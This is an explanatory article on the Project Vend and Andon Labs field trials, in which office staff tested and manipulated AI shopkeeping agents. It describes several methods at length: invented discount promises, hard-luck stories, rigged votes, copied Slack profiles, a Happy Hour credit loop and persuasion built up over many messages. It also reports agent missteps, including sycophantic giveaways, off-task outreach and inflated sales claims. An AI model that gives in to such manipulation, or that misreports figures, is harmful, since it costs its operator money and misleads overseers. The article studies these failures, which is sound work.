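# Company employees as customers in field trials of AI shopkeeping agents

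## What is an AI-run office shop, and who buys from it?

An AI-run office shop is a small self-service shop in a workplace, run by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The model chooses the stock, sets the prices and answers customers, while people carry the boxes and fill the shelves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has set up such shops in the offices of AI companies since early 2025, and most customers have been employees of the host company. The best-documented case is Project Vend, which Andon Labs runs with Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

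A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To run a shop, it has to work as an agent, which means that a program gives it tools, such as web search or a messaging account, carries out the actions it writes down, and returns the results so it can choose its next step. An AI shopkeeping agent repeats this process for weeks or months. Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory and checks they build around the model its scaffolding.

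Andon Labs first tried the idea in software with Vending-Bench, a simulation published in February 2025 in which a model runs a vending-machine business and other models play the suppliers. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, then wanted a field trial with real goods, money and people. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Petersson recalled thinking that a machine in a public place would probably get vandalised. So they pitched the idea to people at Anthropic, for whom they already did safety testing, and Anthropic gave them some space. They had the first version ready in about three days, mostly by replacing the simulated parts of the Vending-Bench code. The customers were therefore people who worked at Anthropic, and they weren't chosen to represent shoppers in general.

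### One order in the first shop

*Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025 after a first phase of about a month, describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. The AI agent that ran it was called Claudius and used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its standing instructions, the agent owned a vending machine, had the task "to generate profits from it", and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic also told the agent it could sell items other than the usual office snacks and drinks.

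One employee asked Claudius for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, on Slack, the chat program that Anthropic's staff use at work. Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. When an order went ahead, Claudius quoted a price in the chat and then emailed a wholesaler. The email tool could not reach the outside world, so Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler, without revealing this to Claudius. Someone from Andon Labs brought the goods to the office and stocked the shop, and Andon Labs charged Claudius an hourly fee for this work. Claudius set the price in the checkout system. The customer took the item and paid, and Claudius could record the new balance in its notes.

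The notes were necessary because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's full history would not have fit. As the conversation moved on, Claudius lost any information it didn't write down or look up again.

Customers paid at the checkout or through the payment app Venmo, but the agent never held money in a bank. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Backlund explained that the agent's "bank account" was an entry in Andon Labs' own database, and that a person reviewed every big purchase before it went through. Andon Labs mostly let the agent buy what it wanted, but the reviewer could still block an order after the agent had agreed to something absurd in the chat, so a ruinous promise would not necessarily cause a large loss.

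The founders had not planned for special orders. Backlund told Latent Space that they had expected the agent to curate snacks, buying more of what sold and occasionally trying something new. Instead, customers asked for odd items over Slack, and these requests soon drove most of the interest in the shop. Petersson had hoped the agent would act like an entrepreneur, who hears a request and waits to see whether five other people want the same thing. It acted more like an assistant, fetching whatever the last person had asked for.

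Sycophancy is a model's inclination to please the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made the agent far too willing to grant requests, including requests for discounts, and the first phase lost money. This weakness only matters if customers can ask for favors, which they can't do at a vending machine with buttons. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the chat was by far the biggest difference between the real shop and the simulation, because it let in so much adversarial input.

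### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (18 December 2025), describes the later shop. Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a customer database like those used by sales departments, and its inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, to make sales at a loss less likely. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on sellers' sites. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering goods.

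Two more agents joined Claudius. One, named Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial requests, with mixed results at best. The other, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, which were in high demand among staff. Andon Labs also changed how Claudius served many customers at once. Previously, a single running agent had to switch between about ten Slack threads, each about a different order, and service suffered. Backlund told Latent Space that in the new version, parallel branches of the same agent each handled a thread and shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

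Anthropic's most important change may have been prompting Claudius to look up a requested product's price and delivery time before answering. In phase one, it had tended to quickly offer a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic counted these required checks among the most effective changes, though quotes went up and waits got longer.

The business also grew. San Francisco got a second machine, and New York and London got one each after employees there complained of feeling left out. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The two phases make a poor before-and-after comparison because the model, tools, instructions and staffing all changed within a few months, and Anthropic noted that no clean line separates the phases. Anthropic still did not train a model specially for shopkeeping, and it added no new defences against jailbreaks, which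 are inputs that get a model to do what its training or its instructions forbid. A person still had to approve purchases.

These events all took place in 2025. A year later, Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the shop had been doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. The troubles of Claudius on Sonnet 3.7 are little evidence of how well a current model can run a shop, but they remain the fullest record of what a particular set of customers did to an AI shopkeeper.

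### The customers

At Anthropic, the shop's customers were employees. One of them, questioning whether a staff discount made sense, told the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", and Claudius agreed. Anthropic called these employees "not entirely typical customers" and reported that they immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave when given the chance to chat with it.

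Other companies later got machines too. Petersson presented Vending-Bench results on the livestream where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok 4 model. About two weeks later, Andon Labs installed a machine at xAI that became known as the Grokbox. Andon Labs' founders told The Cognitive Revolution that the chats there looked much like those at Anthropic, including the jailbreak attempts. By spring 2026, OpenAI also had a machine, and the original was still running at Anthropic's headquarters, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Y Combinator, a startup investor, also had one for a while, and Petersson told Latent Space that most of the AI labs now had their own.

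The only totals for the whole network date from 28 August 2025, in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025):

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Vending machines | 7 |
| Human users | more than 500 |
| Sales (not profits) | more than $14,000 |
| Language models used | 6 |

Andon Labs said the machines stood in the offices of "AI and AI-adjacent companies" but didn't list them. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The businesses are tiny, with average sales of around $2,000 per machine and a little under $30 per user, and a "user" may well be someone who only came to chat. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs stepped in regularly.

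Neither Anthropic's first report nor its second gives the number of customers or the number of attempts to exploit the agent. Without those counts, nobody can work out the attempt rate (the share of customer contacts in which the customer tries to exploit the agent) or the success rate (the share of those attempts that work). A dozen successful tricks could have come from fifteen attempts or from several thousand. An interviewer at Latent Space guessed that perhaps 1,000 people worked in the San Francisco building, but the founders offered no number of their own.

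Andon Labs came closer, reporting that on most days people at each site tried several times to fool or jailbreak the agent. It did not report how many ordinary requests arrived on the same days or how many of the attempts worked. It could probably have provided these numbers, since it also wrote that its network was still small enough for its staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand.

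Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and firms often pay specialists to do it. In an AI lab, the customers did it unasked, several times a day, for fun. Andon Labs called this an effective way to crowdsource safety testing. It conceded that the trials might be less realistic as a result, but thought the trade-off was right for the time being. The results may therefore be a less reliable guide to how an AI agent would perform in ordinary retail.

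### Four traits that set them apart

Staff customers differ from corner-shop customers in at least four ways, any of which could explain a given sale or failure. The effects of these differences are hard to separate inside an AI lab, where the same employee tends to have all four traits. Trials in a newsroom and in shops open to the public are useful mainly because customers there lack some of these traits.

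The obvious difference between these customers and most shoppers is technical skill. Many of them know how language models work and where they tend to fail, and some build them for a living. They could also look for weaknesses in the scaffolding, the software around the model. For a time, the agents saw only the display names of Slack users. Most shoppers would miss a gap like that, but an engineer would notice it, and some users did and exploited it.

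The staff were playful as well as skilled, which helps explain why they spent working hours haggling with the shop. One employee's light-hearted request led Claudius to stock tungsten cubes, which became its signature product. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent had become perhaps the biggest source of internal jokes at every company that had one, and that Andon Labs gave it a memory of individual customers partly to keep the conversations fun. People treated it as a mascot, which encouraged behaviour unusual in an ordinary shop, including requests for products they did not want.

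Everyone at Anthropic could also know that an AI ran the shop, that their colleagues were watching and that a good failure would make a good story. In the same interview, the founders disagreed about how much this awareness matters. Petersson suggested that deployment at AI labs was probably less realistic than the simulation. Backlund was not so sure, arguing that people will mess with a language model anywhere it has a chat window. Petersson accepted this but held that the simulation would be the better guide if nobody knew a model was running the machine. At that stage they had experience only with labs, so neither could have settled the question.

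The last trait is the customers' tie to the model's maker. Anthropic's employees were buying from Claude, their own company's model, in a trial that Anthropic ran. Such customers may want the model to do well, or may feel that finding its flaws is part of their job. Either motive would be unusual in a customer with no such tie. The staff of xAI were likewise dealing with their own company's model, Grok. The strength of the tie at the other sites is unclear because Andon Labs's report doesn't list the model used at each office. Petersson had the impression, without numbers to support it, that Grok was harder to jailbreak than Claude, that xAI's staff responded with more sophisticated attempts, and that Anthropic's staff tended to treat their more emotional agent as a pet. Because each group was dealing with its own company's model, these differences could come from the models, the people,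 or both.

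## How did employees exploit the shopkeeper?

In nearly every published case, an employee messaged the agent and got it to agree to something a shopkeeper should have refused. Only one known trick, a copied Slack profile, exploited the software around the model.

There are at most a couple of dozen published cases, probably a small share of the total. Andon Labs reported that customers made several attempts on most days at every site, which amounts to hundreds a month if each of its seven machines counts as a site. The published cases tend to be attempts that worked or made a good story.

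### Asking for a discount

The simplest method, which involved no deception, was to talk Claudius into giving discounts. According to Anthropic, employees obtained numerous discount codes this way during the first phase, and Claudius then let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's frontier red team, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness. An employee would complain about lacking a discount code that a colleague had. Each code granted this way strengthens the same complaint from customers who still have none. Claudius could have responded by withdrawing everyone's codes. It once announced that it would eliminate them, but it was offering them again within days.

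Other employees claimed discounts that didn't exist. Lewis-Kraus reported in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, that staff made up discount codes and that one of them got 100% off. Logan Graham, who leads the red team, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a member of the team had tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had already committed to a discount. Claudius could not easily check such claims in the first phase, when it had little more than its own notes to go by, but it could have asked to see the promise in writing.

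None of this took technical skill or inside knowledge. Employees only had to be willing to ask, and perhaps to know that a colleague had already done so. Instructions alone didn't stop the agents' sycophancy, since Andon Labs saw them give discounts after explicitly telling them not to.

Anthropic and Andon Labs brought in Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Anthropic reported that the number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it.

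Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour, the chief executive agent, would start out strict but agree to an exception when Claudius replied that a certain customer was in a difficult situation. A customer who had won over Claudius therefore had it arguing for them to Seymour. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so Seymour was a poor check on Claudius.

The 80% fall can't be credited to Seymour alone. Better prompts also helped, and some of the fall probably happened because employees were pressing Claudius less for deals. Anthropic noted that its staff had begun to tire of doing so, largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

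### Hard-luck stories

Early on, some employees tried a type of jailbreak that had been popular about a year before, in which the user falsely claims that someone will die unless the model complies. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually turned these down, but one man got a free bag of chips by saying that he was very poor and had lost his food stamps.

Neither founder explained why the smaller story worked. One possible reason is that the life-and-death version was already well known, so developers had time to train models against it. The low price of chips also matters, since many human shopkeepers would have given a hungry person a bag. The agent's mistake, if it was one, was to believe a well-paid office worker, who had to do nothing more than lie.

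### Invented votes

Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a staff election to name the chief executive, later called Seymour Cash. In Anthropic's account, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name. Someone then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to retake control and install Seymour.

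Petersson gave Latent Space a more elaborate version. One man, who wanted the name "Jimmy Apples", persuaded Claudius that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had pledged every Apple employee's vote. Claudius recorded 164,000 votes and called the result revolutionary for democracy. Later another man argued that the election was really about who should be chief executive and that he was the best candidate. He got his friends to vote for him, won, and resigned the next day.

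These are probably accounts of the same election. Petersson said the Apple votes and the human chief executive were both part of one thread of hundreds of messages, and Mihir is presumably the man who won. The accounts disagree on whether Claudius confused itself or somebody talked it into the mistake, and on whether the winner resigned or the overseers removed him. When Petersson told the Apple story to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, he said only that it happened in "one big vote for something". A tally of exploits should therefore count these accounts as one rigged election that involved several tricks.

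Claudius apparently had no list of eligible voters and no rule against voting for other people. Votes and claims about votes both reached it as text in a Slack thread, and it treated them alike. This can't fully explain the error, because 164,000 votes in an office poll should look absurd even without a list. The agents also gave customers titles on other occasions. Andon Labs saw one create its own board of directors and appoint a trusted customer as chairman.

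To rig the vote, an employee had to know about it, as any member of the Slack channel would. The employee also needed time, friends willing to help, and the ability to lie convincingly.

### False identities

The most technical trick in the published record worked because the agents could see only Slack users' names. At a company that Andon Labs didn't identify, some people created a duplicate of an Andon Labs employee's profile and used it to convince the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

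Copying a profile takes no special ability, so the hard part was noticing the gap. Unlike with the discounts, a better model alone wouldn't have prevented this failure, because no model given only a name could have told the impostor from the real employee. Andon Labs accepted that it could easily have prevented the incident with more foresight. The model was still partly to blame, because it should have found a $5 MacBook suspicious regardless of who asked for it.

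Other customers claimed to be important. In a video by Anthropic, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, an employee recalled posing as the company's leading "legal influencer" and getting a discount code to share with followers. When someone made an expensive purchase and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Colleagues could learn what worked from a shared chat channel, and they then claimed to be influencers too or found other ways to get coupons.

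In another case from Andon Labs, a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked the agent to find new algorithms for processing human language. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that presented the vending business as an "algorithm sourcing service" and asked about licences. A human reviewer stopped the email. The agent had acted on the customer's false claim about the budget, and had also failed to identify the request as unrelated to running a vending machine.

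### Deals with hidden costs

Some employees were open about the terms they proposed, but the agent failed to foresee the consequences. A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Under the terms Seymour Cash drew up, which Anthropic published, the contract covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. If onions cost $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

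Under the contract, the shop would have been betting on the price of onions instead of selling them, and the published terms gave it no fee for doing so. The contract was also illegal, because the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

The potential loss was modest, since the price would have had to double before the shop owed $260. Anthropic didn't say whether the engineer knew about the law, so this may have been a trap or just an odd idea. If it was a trap, it relied on legal trivia and some understanding of finance, not knowledge of language models.

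Staff also tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell at a profit. Gold has a public price, so this was a plain test of whether the agent would check it before selling. Anthropic mentioned the attempts but reported no completed sale.

Petersson gave The Cognitive Revolution a broader explanation for failures like these. He said a model will recognise that an action is wrong or illegal if asked directly, but often won't make the connection when somebody leads it into taking the action. The onion contract fits fairly well, as Seymour cancelled the deal and apologised once a person raised the legal problem. But nobody reported asking the model about onion futures beforehand, so it may also never have linked the law to the request.

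### Happy Hour

The largest recorded numbers come from a "Happy Hour" promotion that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched to increase sales. Everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. Andon Labs published excerpts with invented customer names and didn't identify the company.

Before the exchange began, a customer had asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. The agent gave higher scores to customers who proposed bigger deals, and Andon Labs thought it was focusing far more on the scores than on its profits. Anthropic's staff likewise persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, but that seems harmless.

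A customer called "Mark" then said he saw nothing he wanted to buy and asked whether he could buy credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1, a 98% discount. This was worse for the shop than selling any single item cheaply, because he could spend the credit on anything.

"Ben" offered to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. At first, the agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a sound deal. Ben asked it to recalculate. It correctly calculated that 1,000 credits of $50 came to $50,000, and called the sale a great investment in the business. Moments later, it let Ben pay the $1,000 with the credit he was buying.

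| Step | Cash from Ben | Credit the shop owes Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben orders 1,000 credits of $50 at $1 each | $1,000 due | $50,000 |
| Ben pays the bill with his new credit | $0 | $49,000 |
| Ben pays for $13 of Happy Hour orders with credit | $0 | $48,987 |

The shop owed $49,000 in store credit for which it had received nothing. Andon Labs described this as "a direct loss of $49,000", though strictly it was a debt. The promotions also compounded. At the Happy Hour rate, a customer paid two cents for each dollar of credit, and one dollar of credit bought any item in the shop. If the agent had honored its offers, Ben's remaining credit would have covered 48,987 items of any value.

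The items on offer included a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup. When a customer called "Adam" asked whether the agent sold Cybertrucks, it quoted $1 and put the truck on a $14 bill with three tungsten cubes at $1 each and a $10 bundle.

The agent's arithmetic was correct apart from the first misunderstanding. But it never checked what the goods would cost to buy or questioned why a customer would insist on correcting a sum in his own favour. Andon Labs blamed a misplaced wish to please and a lack of basic judgement, and argued that a human would never sell a Cybertruck for $1. The customers needed very little skill. Paying for credit with the same credit was clever, but any quick-witted person could have thought of it.

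### Paper losses and cash

After someone questioned whether Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It estimated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill, against revenue of $40, and gave its account balance as roughly $1,001. It asked whether to revise the orders and eventually cancelled those made during Happy Hour. The shop couldn't have lost half a million dollars in any case, because all seven machines together had taken in only a little over $14,000, and the person who had to approve purchases would have rejected a Cybertruck.

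The alert also described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although the agent had already let him pay with credit. Andon Labs didn't say whether Ben ever paid any money or what happened to his remaining credit. The $49,000 is best understood as a measure of how bad the agent's promises were. The same is true of the MacBooks, which would have cost the shop a great deal if the agent's promise had been enough to order them.

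Real losses were much smaller. TIME reported that the first shop at Anthropic started with $1,000 and had a net worth of just under $800 after about a month. That loss includes free bags of chips and discount codes as well as ordinary business mistakes. Lewis-Kraus found that net worth fell by 17% on one day in April, when Claudius sold tungsten cubes too cheaply. On a balance near $1,000, that would be about $170, or most of the month's loss. The costliest episode may therefore have resulted less from trickery than from Claudius quoting prices before looking up its costs.

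The employee who posed as an influencer said in the video that Claudius probably went into the red after the rush for coupons, so staff remember the tricks as playing a larger role in the loss. Anthropic never broke down the loss by cause. The $200 that Graham described to CBS News would match the entire loss of the first month, which suggests either that the incident happened later or that the $200 was money the shop failed to earn. An item sold at a $200 discount can still make a profit if its markup was large enough.

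Human approval stopped the expensive promises, but small giveaways were more likely to get through, particularly of stock already in the fridge, which required no new purchase. The cash figures therefore understate what the same agent might have lost with its own bank card. The paper figures overstate it, because a business that let an agent spend freely would presumably set a limit, as Backlund said Andon Labs planned to do.

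### Short and long conversations

The founders noticed that persistence mattered more than any particular argument. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks that came in one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story that someone built up over ten or more. He described the free chips and the Apple votes as interesting exceptions, because those tricks had worked in about two messages.

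A language model bases each reply on all the text in front of it. At the start of a conversation, much of that text is the operator's instructions, including the order to make a profit. After a long exchange, more of it is the customer's story and the agent's own earlier concessions, which make another concession look consistent. Petersson suggested to Latent Space that something similar happened in the long conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash, where the agents' own talk gradually filled the context and crowded out everything else. Andon Labs also observed that reminding an agent of its profit goal could get it to follow that goal again, which fits this explanation.

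Backlund, however, was speaking from memory and gave no counts. Customers also decided for themselves when to stop. Someone who gets a firm refusal may well give up after two messages, while someone who senses the agent weakening will carry on. Long conversations would then succeed more often even if length itself made no difference. To test whether length matters, a tester would have to fix the number of messages in advance and try the same request at each length, and neither company reported doing so.

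If Backlund was right, the most effective method was also among the least technical. An employee had to keep a story consistent and spend a fair amount of time on it, often to save a few dollars on a snack, which most shoppers would not consider worth the time.

This pattern comes from trials of mid-2025 models. By June 2026, the shop ran on a newer version of Claude Sonnet. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become generally better at not quoting prices that were too low, but he didn't say whether long stories still worked on it.

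### What employees failed to get

Claudius gave away snacks and metal cubes, but it refused requests for dangerous goods. Anthropic reported that Claudius refused to fill orders for sensitive items or give instructions for making harmful substances, and listed this among the things it did well. Daniel Freeman, who worked on the project, told TIME that employees had tried and failed to buy illegal items such as methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus also reported a request for broadswords and flails, which Claudius refused, saying "Medieval weapons aren't suitable for a vending machine!"

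The same model could give in to requests for discounts and still refuse requests for drugs because its developers had prepared it only for the second kind. Companies like Anthropic train their models extensively to refuse help with weapons and illegal drugs. They had no comparable reason to train a general-purpose assistant to refuse discounts, and in most conversations giving people what they ask for is the right thing to do. The shop had no special defences, so the refusals probably came from the model's ordinary training.

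The refusals were also easier than they may sound. Asking an office fridge for methamphetamine is an obvious joke, and the employees showed no sign of wanting any. None of the published accounts describes anyone spending ten or more messages on a plausible story for a dangerous item, the approach that Backlund said always worked for other requests. The shop trials show that Claudius could turn down a blunt request for something illegal, but they did not test whether it would have resisted sustained persuasion.

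## How did employees' tastes and perks shape what was sold?

Even employees who paid the asking price often wanted things that ordinary vending machines don't sell. At Anthropic, free drinks were available next to the shop, so nobody needed to buy a Coke there, and staff enjoyed finding out what an AI shopkeeper could get.

### Tungsten cubes

Tungsten is about 70% denser than lead, and a one-inch cube weighs around 0.7 pounds. People buy these cubes mainly for the surprise of picking one up. They were an in-joke in the technology world before Claudius sold any. A Business Insider passage excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic let Claude run a store in its office* describes the tungsten cube as the crypto world's "favorite useless heavy object".

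After one engineer asked Claudius for a tungsten cube, colleagues copied the order, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". Kevin Troy of Anthropic's red team told TIME that at some point it becomes funny for lots of people to order tungsten cubes from an AI that controls a refrigerator. So employees were buying the cubes partly for the joke.

Claudius ordered about 40 cubes. It may have stocked them as it would a snack, since its instructions listed room for about 10 of each product in the machine and 30 in storage. It was right that the cubes would sell, but it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold most of them at a loss.

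Anthropic blamed the cubes for the steepest fall in the shop's value during the first phase. The AI Weirdness blog post *When a chatbot runs your store* describes Anthropic's graph of that value, which fell from $1,000 to about $850, recovered to $900, then dropped to $750 when Claudius bought the cubes. That last drop is 17%, which matches the one-day loss that Lewis-Kraus reported.

If the whole fall came from that one order, Claudius lost an average of $150 ÷ 40 = $3.75 per cube. Charging $5 more per cube would have turned the loss into a $50 gain, and people buying a cube as a joke might well have paid it. Anthropic also thought the metal items could have had high margins. The staff's odd taste therefore gave Claudius a good opportunity, but it also made careless pricing more expensive, since pricing an item 20% too low loses cents on a chocolate bar but dollars on a block of metal.

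In the second phase, Clothius, the agent in charge of branded goods, made a profit on some but not all types of cube. Anthropic reported that this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Anthropic didn't say whether the shop paid for the machine. If Andon Labs did, the margins on etched cubes don't include the machine's cost.

The fashion for cubes seems to have lasted. Lewis-Kraus heard that they sat on almost all the desks at Anthropic's headquarters. If about 1,000 people work there, that would take far more than 40 cubes, so either the shop sold many more later or the description is exaggerated.

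### Special orders

Many of the other requests were for imported food and drink. Besides Chocomel, the Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius stocked Japanese cider and Australian Tim Tam biscuits, although the biscuit supply was unreliable. An interviewer at Latent Space said staff used Claudius to find things they couldn't buy locally.

Taking such orders over Slack turned the snack shop into a purchasing service. A snack shop buys a case of something, sells it over several weeks and learns from what runs out, and its main risk is unsold stock. A purchasing service buys single items for particular customers, so it has little unsold stock as long as they pay first. But it has to find a supplier, estimate shipping and quote a price for something it may never have sold before, with little help from past sales. Each item also takes more work to order and deliver.

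Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but special orders exposed its main weakness, quoting prices. It later announced a pre-order service at an employee's suggestion, and Andon Labs eventually redesigned the machine to include drawers for custom orders.

Claudius's instructions allowed unusual items and its chat channel let anyone ask for them, so the customers were only partly responsible for this change. Employees at another workplace with the same setup might also make strange requests, but they would probably ask for tungsten less often.

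The clearest missed opportunity was a special order. An employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that American websites sell for $15. The margin before shipping would have been:

$100 − $15 = $85

Even after shipping and Andon Labs' handling fee, this one sale could have recovered a good part of the month's loss. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind "for future inventory decisions".

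The offer of $100 for a $15 product made the order worthwhile even without other buyers, so Claudius could have asked for the money and then placed the order. Its answer would have been sensible for an ordinary request, since Petersson had wanted the agent to check for wider demand first.

The offer may not have been serious, because anyone who wanted Irn-Bru could have ordered it online for much less. Perhaps the employee was testing whether Claudius would notice an easy profit. The case is good evidence that Claudius failed to compare the offer with the cost, but we can learn very little from it about what people will pay for Irn-Bru.

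### Free drinks and a staff discount

Claudius charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero, even though employees could get one for free from the fridge beside it. Some people would probably have paid $3.00 in an office without free drinks. At Anthropic, lowering the price would hardly have helped, so Claudius needed to replace the Coke Zero with something staff couldn't get for free.

Claudius couldn't see the other fridge, so it had some excuse for initially stocking the drink, but none for continuing after a customer pointed out the problem.

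The office's free drinks probably took away much of the shop's ordinary trade, since everyday drinks are usually a steady source of income for a vending machine. This left the shop more dependent on imported treats, metal cubes and other things the office didn't provide. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs compared sales at offices with and without free drinks, so nobody knows how large the effect was.

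Claudius also misjudged its market by offering Anthropic employees a 25% discount. If staff made up 99% of customers, as one employee told it, and if they all used the discount and bought the same things as everyone else, the average revenue per item would have been:

0.99 × 75% + 0.01 × 100% = 75.25% of the list price

The discount would have cut revenue by almost a quarter. A $3.00 item would have brought in about $2.26 on average, and Claudius would have had to set its list prices about 33% above cost to break even. The employee's figure for the share of customers who were staff was meant to make a point and wasn't an exact count, but a slightly lower share would change little. With 95% staff, the average would still be only 76.25% of the list price.

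The same discount would do little harm in a shop open to the public. If one customer in ten worked for the company, a 25% staff discount would lower average revenue by only 2.5%. Claudius had copied an ordinary retail perk without accounting for who its customers were. This calculation excludes the extra discount codes that employees got by haggling with Claudius.

### Company merchandise

Employees also wanted goods with the company's name on them. Technology companies often give these away, but Lewis-Kraus found that Anthropic had a near-total ban on branded merchandise, apparently for security reasons. A sign at the exit reminded staff to hide their badges when they left. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that merchandise was one of the biggest types of request, which is why they created Clothius.

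The ban may have increased this demand by giving staff more reason to buy what the office withheld. Similarly, the free fridge reduced demand for Coke Zero because staff had little reason to buy what the office gave them. This is only a plausible explanation, since Anthropic didn't connect the ban with the sales. It is also unclear how a shop in Anthropic's own office could sell Anthropic-branded goods under the ban.

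The most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Anthropic published a chart showing the number sold and profit margin for the 15 best-selling products across all its machines. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the stress ball led the chart with a margin of more than 40%, while hats sold at a loss of 50%.

A profit margin is usually the profit divided by the selling price. Anthropic didn't publish the real prices, but if a stress ball and a hat each sold for $10, on that definition a 40% margin would mean the stress ball cost the shop $6, and a −50% margin would mean the hat cost it $15.

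A shop can charge more for something unavailable elsewhere. Employees could easily look up the price of a can of Coke, but not of a stress ball with their employer's logo. But the shop lost money on hats with its own name, "Vendings and Stuff", even though nobody else sold them. Anthropic wasn't entirely sure why the hats had been so cheap.

The chart is a poor guide to what staff would have bought at sensible prices. It ranks products by the number sold, which favours cheap items, and the hats may have made the list partly because they were underpriced. It also gives margins as percentages, so it can't show which products earned the most money. An expensive cube with a 10% margin could earn more than a stress ball with a 40% margin. And because the chart combines San Francisco, New York and London, it can't show whether the offices had the same tastes.

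### The chief executive's figures

Some of the most detailed revenue figures come from a message that Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, sent to Claudius. It gives one day's revenue and the progress towards a target for the third quarter:

| Item | Seymour's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that day | $408.75, or 208% of target | Implies a daily target of about $197 |
| Revenue so far that quarter | $2,649.20, or 17.7% of target | The percentage is correct |
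| Target for the quarter | $15,000 | |
| Revenue still needed | $12,287.25 | $15,000 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80 |

Seymour's gap is $63.55 too small. It would be correct if the shop had taken in $2,712.75, so Seymour may have combined figures from different times or made a subtraction error. The error is small, but it is a reason not to treat the message as a financial record. During one overnight chat, the two agents also celebrated a sales pipeline "across 4 continents", when Anthropic's machines were on only two.

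If the other figures are right, that one day brought in about 15% of the quarter's revenue so far. Such uneven sales would fit a business that depended on large special orders, although Seymour didn't say what had sold. The target was also very ambitious, since it was about as much as the whole network had sold by late August, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

None of these figures measures profit. In the same message, Seymour banned margins below 50%. If Claudius had followed that rule, at least half of the $408.75 would have been left after paying for the goods. The hats show that the agents didn't apply the rule to everything, and later refunds could have reduced the day's revenue.

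### What other customers might buy

The Anthropic sales show that customers who can ask for any product may not ask for snacks, but they don't show whether the same shop would sell more or less elsewhere. An office without free drinks would probably buy more Coke Zero, but a company that gives away T-shirts would probably order fewer of them, and customers who didn't share the joke about tungsten would have little use for it.

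The pricing mistakes are more likely to carry over to other shops. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once in the first phase, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. Fruit is an ordinary product, and an agent can notice that it sells quickly without understanding AI researchers' humour. Quoting a price before checking the cost would also be a mistake in any shop, though it would probably do less damage in one that sold the same 20 snacks every week, because the agent would have fewer unfamiliar products to price.

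The Decoder reads Anthropic's weekly chart as showing a steady profit from October 2025. By then the business had newer models, better tools and a line of branded goods for Anthropic employees. Anthropic didn't report the profits on snacks and merchandise separately, so it's unclear whether the snacks alone would have made money.

Newer models have improved the agents' pricing, but the shop still caters to playful customers. Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that Seymour was handling new projects, such as its plan to sell a mystery box. Mystery box buyers pay partly for the surprise, much as the first cube buyers paid for the joke.

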